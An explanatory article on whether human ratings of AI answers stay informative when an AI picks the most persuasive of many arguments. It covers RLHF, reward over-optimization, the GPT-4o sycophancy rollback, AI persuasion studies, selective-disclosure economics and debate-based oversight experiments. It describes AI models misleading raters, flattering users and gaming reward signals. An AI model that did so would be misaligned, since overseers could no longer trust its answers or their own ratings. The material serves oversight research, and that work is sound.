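# Measuring whether human judgments stay informative when an AI selects the arguments

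## Human approval as a measure of correctness

People's ratings of an AI system's answers are good evidence of which answers are correct only if people accept right answers more often than wrong ones. An AI system can make this less likely by producing many arguments for the same answer and presenting the one most likely to persuade the rater. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the arguments they see have been selected this way. Their concern comes from how companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

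### How ratings train a model

A language model is first trained to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model with only this training completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continues into scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

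Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods of further training, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions by training it on examples of requests and good responses. They then show people several of the model's outputs, ask which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Given a question and an answer, the reward model returns a score, which is high if people would probably like the answer. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method trains the model on whole responses and gives it a signal about what to avoid as well as what to produce.

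Developers no longer rely only on human ratings. For mathematics and code, they often reward a model when its answer passes a program's check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. But human preferences remain in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the tasks it pays workers to do. Their judgment matters most where no program can check the answer.

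### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three easily confused quantities. The first is whether the answer is correct, or more broadly whether it is what the developers want. Experts with unlimited time could usually determine this, but employing them would be too expensive for large-scale training. The second is whether a person, typically working alone and under time pressure, approves the answer. The third is the reward model's score, which is used in place of human approval because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

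The score can differ from the person's approval because the reward model is an imperfect copy. Lambert mentions language models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, the language model's score kept rising on that reward model but no longer rose on the other. Lambert calls this over-optimization and connects it with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

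Developers can catch much of this by showing the answers to people, who dislike repeated fragments. This remedy fails when people approve a wrong answer, because asking more people of the same sort, under the same conditions, will tend to produce more approval. Wen and colleagues point to earlier findings that raters rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that imitates these raters well will also imitate their mistakes.

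Researchers dispute how often ordinary training exploits those mistakes. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF raised people's approval with hardly any gain in correctness, but ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* gives good reason to suspect that faults in their training set-up produced much of the effect. The critics still agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that this incentive has already had an effect in deployed products that optimized for users' feedback.

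In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that it had trained with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update because users in small trials seemed to like it. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause this and that the signal from users' clicks probably amplified it. Its account contains no figures on factual errors, so the incident is evidence that user approval can differ from what a developer wants, which includes more than correctness.

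### Counting verdicts

Approval can rise while correctness stays the same, as an invented example shows. A hardware shop runs a chat assistant that answers questions about home repair, such as whether a certain glue will hold on a certain plastic. Out of 100 answers, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Customers accept or reject each answer, and the shop uses their verdicts to train a new version. The new version gives the same 100 answers but adds to each a brisk explanation and a mention of the manufacturer's data sheet, which hardly any customers open. The shop has since tested every glue, so it knows which answers were right. In experiments of this kind, the customers are called the judges, and the shop's test results are the ground truth, which is hidden from the judges while they decide.

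| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, correct answers | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Old version, wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| New version, correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| New version, wrong answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A judge can accept a correct answer, reject a correct answer, accept a wrong answer or reject a wrong answer. The counts of these four outcomes give three rates.

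- The **approval rate** is the share of all answers that judges accept. It rises from 55% to 84%.
- The **true acceptance rate** is the share of correct answers that judges accept. It rises from 75% to 90%.
- The **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong answers that judges accept. It rises from 25% to 75%. Wen and colleagues, like many others, use the name "false positive rate".

The new assistant is exactly as good as the old one, but a manager who sees only the approval rate will conclude that it is much better. Customers have become worse at judging the answers. They were right in 75 of 100 verdicts on the old version and 64 of 100 on the new one, when accepting every answer unread would have made them right in 60. A higher approval rate can come from better answers or from judges who are easier to please, and telling which requires knowing the ground truth and counting the correct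 and wrong answers separately.

### When a verdict is informative

A verdict is informative if it changes how likely the answer is to be correct, for someone who knows how such verdicts relate to the truth. In the shop, any answer has a 60% chance of being correct before a customer looks at it. With the old version, a customer's acceptance raised that chance to 82% (45 out of 55), and a rejection lowered it to 33% (15 out of 45). With the new version, an acceptance raises it only to 64% (54 out of 84). A rejection still lowers it to about 38% (6 out of 16), but customers now reject only 16 answers in 100. The verdicts are still informative overall, but most are acceptances, which now provide almost no information.

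A verdict is informative exactly when judges accept correct and wrong answers at different rates. If the rates are equal, the accepted answers contain the same proportion of correct answers as the whole set, and so do the rejected ones.

Judgment can fail in three ways here, and they call for different remedies.

Approval can be high even when it doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose customers accept 48 of the 60 correct answers and 32 of the 40 wrong ones, which is 80% in both cases. Of the 80 accepted answers, 60% are correct, the same share as among all 100 answers.

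*Customers accept wrong answers more often than correct ones.* Suppose instead that customers accept only 30 of the 60 correct answers and again 32 of the 40 wrong ones, perhaps because the right advice sounds odd and the wrong advice sounds like common sense. An accepted answer is now correct 48% of the time and a rejected one 79% of the time. These verdicts are informative by the definition above, since anyone who had the counts would be right more often by reversing them. But people who rely on verdicts rarely have the counts. A developer who trains on these verdicts as given will push the model towards wrong answers, which is worse than training on noise.

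*The judge is overconfident.* Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that turn out right. Suppose customers who accept an answer from the old version of the assistant report being 95% sure of it, but only 82% of the answers they accept are correct. Their verdicts are still useful, and a developer with a record of past verdicts could discount the stated confidence. Discounting can't help if the verdicts carry no information, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that they carry any. If 60% of all answers are correct, a customer who says "60% likely" about every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the manager tell which answers are correct.

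An experiment that reports only accuracy or only confidence can therefore miss the failure that matters for its purpose. The later measures all start from the four counts and the judges' stated confidence.

### Persuasion in 2026

A little polish swayed the customers in the example, and the AI systems of 2026 can do much more than that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

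The human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash bonuses. They moved people by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved people by a further 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed, for any moment in their old conversations, what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters did not improve by a statistically detectable amount, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

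The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

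The study measured changes in attitude and, in its final experiment, donations to charity. It did not measure accuracy, so it does not prove that people can no longer judge what an AI tells them. There is no answer key for whether Britain should adopt a policy, so nobody could fill in the table of verdicts for these conversations, and people whose attitudes changed a lot could still have ended up better informed. The finding about unnoticed falsehoods comes closest to such proof, but it concerns people's general impression of their conversation partner. A verdict on a particular answer, from a judge whose job is to get it right, might be more reliable.

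Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the advantage probably does not extend outside the lab, and that AI's persuasive abilities are harder to assess than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it is hard to get unpaid people to give text fifteen minutes of sustained attention, and that the effects had mostly faded when they surveyed participants again five to ten months later. These limits are serious for political campaigns but matter much less for training language models. Paid raters already read what the AI has written, and their ratings enter the training data long before any change of mind has had time to fade.

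## Why a selected argument is weaker evidence

An argument can be true in every word and still be weak evidence if it was selected from many for its persuasiveness. Suppose a salesman glues twenty joints and shows a customer only the one that held. The customer learns much less than if the salesman had glued a single joint and it had held, because even a poor glue holds sometimes. People who rate AI answers are in the customer's position whenever the AI has written many arguments and shown them only the most persuasive. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, prosecutors and exam candidates in place of the AI.

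### A model with n arguments

This model uses invented numbers for illustration. An AI gives an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. An argument written at random for that answer convinces the judge with probability 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The AI writes n independent arguments and shows the judge a convincing one if it finds any, or an unconvincing one if it doesn't. Experimenters call this kind of search best-of-n.

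All n arguments fail with probability 0.7ⁿ if the answer is right and 0.9ⁿ if it is wrong. The AI therefore finds a convincing argument with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ for a right answer and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for a wrong one. The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strongly a convincing argument favours the answer. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

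By Bayes' rule, a judge should multiply the odds that the answer is right by this ratio. If the odds start out even, a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

| Arguments written (n) | AI finds a convincing one, answer right | AI finds a convincing one, answer wrong | Likelihood ratio | Answer is right, given a convincing argument | Answer is right, given none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
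| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 75% | 44% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 96% | 1.04 | 51% | 0.05% |

As n grows, the AI could more easily have found an equally convincing argument if the answer had been wrong. At n = 30 it would almost always have succeeded, so a convinced judge has learnt almost nothing. This is true even though the arguments themselves don't get worse, and the judge might read the same text, word for word, at n = 1 and at n = 30.

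Making wrong answers harder to defend only increases the number of arguments the AI needs to find a convincing one. If an argument for a wrong answer convinced the judge one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, the AI would need about 300 arguments instead of 30 to make a convincing one nearly worthless as evidence, and a language model can easily write 300 drafts of a paragraph.

Two of the model's assumptions make it too pessimistic. It treats drafts as independent attempts, but drafts from one language model tend to resemble each other, so thirty of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. It also assumes that every wrong answer has a convincing argument somewhere. If a fifth of wrong answers had none, however long the AI searched, the likelihood ratio would level off at 1.25, and a convincing argument would always leave the answer at least 56% likely to be right. How informative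 a convincing argument remains therefore depends heavily on how many wrong answers have none, which only experiments can establish.

### Judges who know about the selection and judges who don't

An aware judge knows n and the two probabilities, so they can work out the figures in the table. An unaware judge treats every argument as a random draw, so they are 75% sure of the answer after a convincing argument, whatever n is. At n = 30, this judge is 75% sure of answers that are right 51% of the time.

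When both judges start from even odds, they still give the same verdicts and differ only in the confidence they state. The aware judge is 51% confident that the answer is right, which is enough to accept it.

The two judges reach different verdicts when fewer answers are right. Suppose 30% of answers are right and both judges know this. After a convincing argument, the aware judge puts the chance that the answer is right at 56% if the AI wrote one argument, 51% if it wrote three and 49% if it wrote four. With four or more, the aware judge rejects every answer, whether or not the argument is convincing, and is right 70% of the time. The unaware judge still accepts every answer that comes with a convincing argument. When the AI writes 30 arguments, the unaware judge accepts 97% of the answers and is right about 33% of the time.

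Awareness protects the judge here, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted to learn something from the verdicts. A judge who rejects everything accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, namely zero. (The aware judge's stated probabilities would still be useful, since they are higher after a convincing argument than after a failed one.)

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) finds a similar loss in a model of policy proposals. In its example, a proposer picks one policy from several, and a responder, who may be unable to evaluate it, approves or rejects it. A policy chosen at random would give the responder an average gain of 1. If the proposer always puts forward his own favourite and the responder can't evaluate it, her expected gain falls to 0.17 with three policies to choose from and becomes negative with four, so she rejects everything. In a second case, the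 proposer has eight policies and the responder can evaluate the proposal a quarter of the time. Because she might detect a bad proposal, he usually prefers a policy that benefits both sides, where one exists, to gambling that she can't evaluate his choice. He proposes a policy that benefits both about 84% of the time. She still approves only 34% of proposals, and both would do better if the policy were chosen at random.

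Real people are somewhere between aware and unaware. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured where 414 students in New York fell between the two. The experimenters chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D, and A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a second student, the receiver. The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more the higher that estimate was, and receivers earned more the closer it was to the truth. Everyone knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

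When the sender had one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives for a random ball. They put it at 64% when the sender had fifty balls to choose from. If all senders had shown their best ball, the correct figure would have been 50%, because fifty draws from the yellow urn nearly always include an A.

A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided showing misleading ones when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. Their restraint made an A better evidence than the theory predicts, but receivers were still too trusting. Farina and colleagues found that, for equally favourable messages, guesses were 17 points lower with fifty balls than with one, while the senders' actual behaviour justified a drop of 26.

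These receivers knew the contents of both urns and the number of draws, and they played thirty rounds, learning the truth after each. Someone rating an AI's argument usually has none of these advantages, and so will probably correct for less than two-thirds of the selection. The AI may also be a less scrupulous sender, since training on approval alone would give it no reason to hold back a misleading argument.

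### Why a little selection can help

A failed search is also evidence against the answer, and a longer failed search is stronger evidence. If the AI writes one argument and it doesn't convince the judge, the answer is still 44% likely to be right, because most arguments for right answers fail too. If the AI writes thirty arguments and none convinces the judge, the chance that the answer is right is about 1 in 1,900.

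Selection therefore has two opposite effects, which Farina and colleagues call imitation and revelation. In imitation, wrong answers increasingly come with the same convincing arguments as right ones, which makes those arguments less informative. In revelation, the wrong answers that still lack a convincing argument become easier to identify. Revelation is stronger at first in the n-argument model, where a judge who accepts when convinced and otherwise rejects is right 60% of the time at n = 1, 71% at n = 5 and 52% at n = 30. With a single random argument, most right answers fail to convince the judge. A few more attempts let most right answers succeed while most wrong ones still fail, and after that the answers that gain a convincing argument are mostly wrong.

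Farina and colleagues credit Fishman and Hagerty (1990) with showing that when each piece of evidence can only be good or bad, information need not fall steadily as the number of draws grows. In their own experiment, information rose and then fell when senders could show three balls. They calculated how closely the guesses of an ideal receiver, who knew how senders really behaved, would have tracked the colour of the urn. The correlation rose from 0.73 when senders had three balls to 0.82 when they had ten, then dropped to 0.39 when they had fifty. The rise is less certain than the drop, because its statistical significance depends on which test is used. When senders could show only one ball, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.43 to 0.38 across the same three conditions. In theory it should have fallen to 0.06, but the scrupulous senders kept it higher.

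The benefit of mild selection depends on the judge seeing the cases where the AI has no convincing argument. If the AI stays silent in those cases, or switches to an answer it can defend better, the judge misses the most informative ones.

### Persuading a judge who knows the rules

So far, the AI has searched blindly for whatever convinces the judge. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the persuader more control and asked how much he could gain from a perfectly rational judge who knows exactly how the persuader produces his evidence.

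In their main example, a prosecutor faces a courtroom judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this proportion. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), and the judge sees his choice. He must then report the result truthfully.

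With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 of 100 cases. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants and is right in all of them. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. It incriminates 60 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent, and clears the other 40, all innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge therefore considers guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that in a tie she does what the prosecutor wants. This assumption matters little, because he could break the tie by incriminating very slightly fewer innocent people.

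The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty. She is right about 30 of the convicted and all 40 of the acquitted, so she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had heard no evidence.

She hasn't made a mistake, because Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started from. They do: 40% of the time she believes guilt is impossible, and 60% of the time she thinks it is 50% likely. The prosecutor has arranged for her to be certain of innocence when he loses and just persuaded enough to convict when he wins. Her verdicts are still informative in the sense used earlier, since she convicts all of the guilty and 43% of the innocent. But knowing the rules guarantees only that she does no worse than if she ignored the evidence.

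All this relies on what economists call commitment, meaning that the prosecutor fixes his investigation before he knows how it will turn out and can't distort or hide the result. The n-argument model shows why commitment helps a persuader. If 30% of answers are right, an aware judge would accept 39% of the answers from an AI known to write exactly three arguments, but none from an AI known to write four. The AI would therefore gain from a credible promise to stop at three. But if the judge believed the promise, the AI could get even more answers accepted by writing a fourth argument, so it would have a reason to break the promise. A judge who understands this won't believe the promise unless something enforces it.

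Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong and point to places where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it in a major medical journal. They also show that a persuader without commitment can never gain more than one who has it, so the prosecutor's 60% is best treated as a ceiling on what any persuader could get from fully informed, rational judges. A trained AI is partly committed, because training settles how it will argue before a question arrives, but the people rating it seldom know how it was trained to argue. Uninformed judges can be much easier to persuade, like the unaware judge who accepted 97% of answers when 30% were right.

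### Assuming the worst about what is missing

A judge can respond to selection by assuming that anything left unsaid is unfavourable. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a seller of boxed apples to show how powerful this response can be. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague about it, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by revealing the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because each seller who speaks up gives buyers more reason to think badly of those who stay silent.

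Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is withheld, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. The seller must be able to make claims, and buyers to check them, at no cost. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and notice when he withholds some of it. An AI's argument rarely meets these conditions, because the judge often can't tell whether the argument is sound, whereas a buyer can easily check whether a box contains six apples. Unravelling is more plausible for the checkable parts of an answer, such as whether a program passed its tests. A judge who knows that the AI ran the tests but hears nothing about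 the outcome has good reason to assume that the program failed.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, perhaps for lack of time. Full disclosure is then impossible, and in equilibrium the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer expects this and discounts them. Readers of AI output are in this position because a language model can write far more than anyone can read, so even the most sceptical reader receives a selection. Milgrom mentions but doesn't explore the case in which the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has, which is the usual case for AI.

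People are also less suspicious of missing information than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they received repeated feedback. Raters of AI answers to hard questions get little such feedback, because nobody has told them which of their past verdicts were wrong.

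### When the best of many is better evidence than one at random

Heavy selection destroys information in the n-argument model, but *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection can sometimes improve evidence without limit.

In one of their applications, an examiner wants to learn a candidate's ability. She can ask one question at random, or let the candidate pick his favourite out of k questions. The French examination for teachers and professors lets candidates choose between two subjects. Suppose that performance on a question equals ability plus luck. A candidate who can foresee how he would do chooses the question on which he is luckiest. An examiner who knows this can subtract the expected amount of luck from his mark. How accurately she can then judge his ability depends on how unpredictable the remaining luck is.

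If luck follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, it is more predictable on the best of ten questions than on a random one. Luck on the best question averages 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its spread is only 0.59 times that of a random question. Very large strokes of luck are so rare that almost everybody's best question is about equally lucky. If luck follows an exponential distribution, in which large strokes of luck are more common, the spread is 1.24 times that of a random question, so luck on the best of ten is less predictable.

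Di Tillio and colleagues found exactly when more selection helps an evaluator who sees a single selected observation. Let F(x) be the probability that luck is at most x. More selection helps her if the logarithm of −log F(x) is concave in x, and harms her if it is convex. It is linear for the Gumbel distribution, where selection neither helps nor harms because it adds a constant to everyone's luck and leaves the spread unchanged. Roughly, selection helps if very lucky results are rarer than under the Gumbel distribution and harms if they are more common. For example, if luck is normally distributed, an examiner who lets the candidate choose from an ever larger set of questions eventually learns his ability exactly.

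They also prove that seeing the best of several results and seeing the worst can't both leave an informed evaluator worse off than seeing one at random. Seeing a random result is equivalent to seeing either the better or the worse of two without knowing which. Being told which can't hurt the evaluator, so at least one of the two, seeing the better result or seeing the worse, must be worth at least as much as seeing a random one.

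In the exam, ability raises the whole range of performance, so a strong candidate's best answer beats a weak candidate's. In the n-argument model, however, "convincing" is the highest grade an argument can get, and with enough attempts both right and wrong answers will have an argument that gets it. Farina and colleagues prove that when evidence has a limited number of grades and every grade is possible whatever the truth, the information in a fixed number of selected pieces eventually vanishes. For AI, the effect of a long search depends on whether the best argument for a right answer looks better to the judge than the best argument for a wrong one. If it does, the search could improve people's judgment, but once people can no longer tell the two apart, it will make their judgment uninformative.

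Even favourable selection does harm if the judge is unaware of it. An examiner who doesn't know that candidates choose from ten questions will overrate every candidate by 1.54 standard deviations of luck and pass many who should fail. In one version of the model, the sender secretly decides how many results to collect, and the evaluator infers the number from the cost of collecting them. If collecting is cheap and luck is normally distributed, the evaluator can do better by reading one selected result than by paying to read a random sample of any size. This result could favour letting an AI select the arguments, since AI drafts are very cheap and human reading is expensive, but only if raters can guess how hard the AI searched and correct for it.

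### Predictions an experiment could test

The simplest experiment varies n and counts acceptances of right and wrong answers separately. In the n-argument model, going from five arguments to thirty raises acceptance of right answers by 17 percentage points and of wrong answers by 55. Rejections should become rarer and more reliable as n grows. If they only become rarer, judges are rejecting answers for reasons unrelated to how hard the answers are to defend.

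An experimenter can also tell some judges how the AI selected its argument and leave the others to assume that it is typical. When half the answers are right, knowing the selection rule should lower judges' confidence but change few verdicts. When only 30% are right, it should make judges reject many more answers, including right ones, as the cherry-picking model implies. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) used a related design, in which the persuader was either a person or a robot and sometimes had no private information. A robot is useful because the experimenter can fix its selection rule and describe it exactly to the judge.

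Bayesian persuasion theory sets a limit on how many answers rational judges can accept when an AI selects the arguments. If fewer than half of the answers are right, the limit is twice the share that are right, provided the judges know that share, understand how the AI selects its arguments, and earn the same for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one. With 30% right, they can accept at most 60%, however skilful the arguments. Judges who accept 75% must be overrating the evidence, and the experimenter can conclude this from the approval rate and the share of right answers alone. An approval rate below the limit doesn't show whether judges are overrating the evidence.

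An experimenter can test for unravelling by letting the AI withhold the result of a check that the judge knows it has run. Fully sceptical judges would treat a missing result as a failure. Judges who behaved like the participants in Jin and colleagues' study would be too lenient at first and would improve only if they learnt the truth after each round.

Testing the exam model requires judges to rate each argument's strength on a fine scale, because yes-or-no ratings don't record differences among the strongest arguments. The experimenter then compares the ratings of the best of n arguments for right answers with those for wrong answers. If the gap between the two averages grows relative to the spread of the ratings as n rises, selection is making the arguments better evidence. If both sets of ratings cluster at the top of the scale, the judges can no longer use the strength of the argument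 to tell right answers from wrong ones.

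## Choosing the questions, the judges and their pay

Testing these predictions requires questions that the experimenter can answer but the judges can't check alone. If judges can work out the answer themselves, they can ignore the AI's argument, and the experiment measures only their own knowledge. The experimenter therefore has to find judges who can't do this, or put capable judges at a disadvantage.

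### Sandwiching

This approach goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, a language model that had more information about illness than the people who give health advice on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. She wanted researchers to practise getting good answers from models that have more knowledge than the people supervising them.

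Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned her proposal, called sandwiching, into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable AI, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

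Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in their own experiment. They used published answer keys in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. On exam questions from the MMLU collection, participants answered 57% correctly alone and 75% with the model's help. This showed that ordinary question sets can provide the gap in knowledge, but it did not test selected arguments, because the model was trying to help and had no assigned answer to defend. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design. Non-experts describe software they want, an AI writes it, and success is measured by how close they come to what expert supervision achieves.

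### Ways to put the judge at a disadvantage

Recruiting real non-experts comes closest to the situation of people who rate AI answers, but people's knowledge varies. Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to the exam questions and excluded the results of one who scored 84% without help. They also excluded a very fast reader's results on another task. They had little choice, since neither person was a non-expert in the relevant sense, but they acknowledge that such exclusions make it harder to notice when the model's help is useless.

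A time limit is easier to impose, and it resembles paid rating work. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. But a judge with some access to the story may spend the time searching it instead of weighing the argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suspect that this happened in earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, who gave judges 90 seconds with the text and found that debate didn't help them.

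Michael and colleagues therefore hid the text from their judges, who saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations. This puts every judge at the same disadvantage and means they can reach the answer only through the arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, chose the same method after trying tasks in which AI judges had all the information that the AI advisers had. In those tasks, debates didn't make the judges more accurate than they were on their own, even when the advisers were stronger models.

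The experimenter can also use a weaker AI as the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges that included much weaker models. Changing the judge adjusts the gap in ability between judge and debater, which can be a gap in mathematical or logical skill. AI judges are also cheap enough for very large experiments, and this one took about five million calls to the models. But AI judges make different mistakes from people. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and were overconfident about debates on which human judges were underconfident. Results from AI judges are useful for choosing which experiments to run with people, but can't replace those experiments.

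### The QuALITY questions

Bowman, Michael, Khan and their colleagues all used questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are old science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library. One of the easier questions asks what a character called Russell fears most. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. (He fears being lost and alone.)

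Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it. Five other people then read each question and its four options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to choose an answer. A separate group of three or five people read the whole text with no time limit and earned a bonus for each answer that matched the majority's. This group also reported whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text was needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. Writers earned a bonus for questions that most timed readers got wrong and most untimed readers got right.

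Most hurried readers were wrong on about half of the questions, the hard subset, which shows that a quick search won't find the answer to these. When new people read the stories without a time limit, their majority vote matched the answer key on 89% of the hard questions, and this agreement provides the ground truth. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text is right only 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

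Michael and colleagues kept only hard questions about Gutenberg stories that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because one quotation could settle those. They cut each question's four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. Khan and colleagues used similar filters and checked each pair by hand, removing options such as "all of the above".

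The choice of wrong answer affects what the experiment can show. In the n-argument model, heavy selection makes arguments worthless only if wrong answers have convincing arguments too. The best distractor probably has one, since people who had read the whole story found it the most tempting wrong option. An experiment that uses it may therefore overstate how often people would accept an ordinary wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues paired the correct answer with a random wrong one, which avoids this problem but includes some answers that nobody could defend. Khan and colleagues preferred the distractor because AI models often conceded when told to argue for an implausible answer, which revealed the correct one.

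### What fiction adds and what a hidden story leaves out

Fiction keeps judges from relying on what they already know, because facts about an invented character appear only in the story. In Michael and colleagues' study, before reading any argument, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right in 91% of debates. Judges can still sometimes guess the right answer from the options. People who saw only the question and the two answers in Khan and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time. AI judges were right 48% of the time, which suggests they weren't remembering the stories from their training data.

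Hiding the story puts the judge in the position of Milgrom's buyer, who faces a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. This makes it a good test of selected evidence but a poor model of an AI that reasons better than its judge. The judges in these experiments could have answered the questions if they had read the story, and a well-chosen quotation could give them most of what they needed. But someone who can't follow a mathematical proof gains little from seeing every line of it. An AI could show that person the whole proof and still mislead them with an error they wouldn't notice.

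Kenton and colleagues call the hidden-text gap artificial for this reason. They expect future AI to surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, as well as in access to information. Michael and colleagues add that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition built up from many cases, may not fit into short quotations.

One way to learn how much this matters is to ask the same questions with both kinds of gap. Kenton and colleagues did this with GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one version, the advisers had an article explaining the answer and the judge didn't. In the other, nobody had an article, so the advisers' only advantage was their greater ability. They used AI judges, but the same comparison would work with people.

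### Recruiting judges without using the answer key

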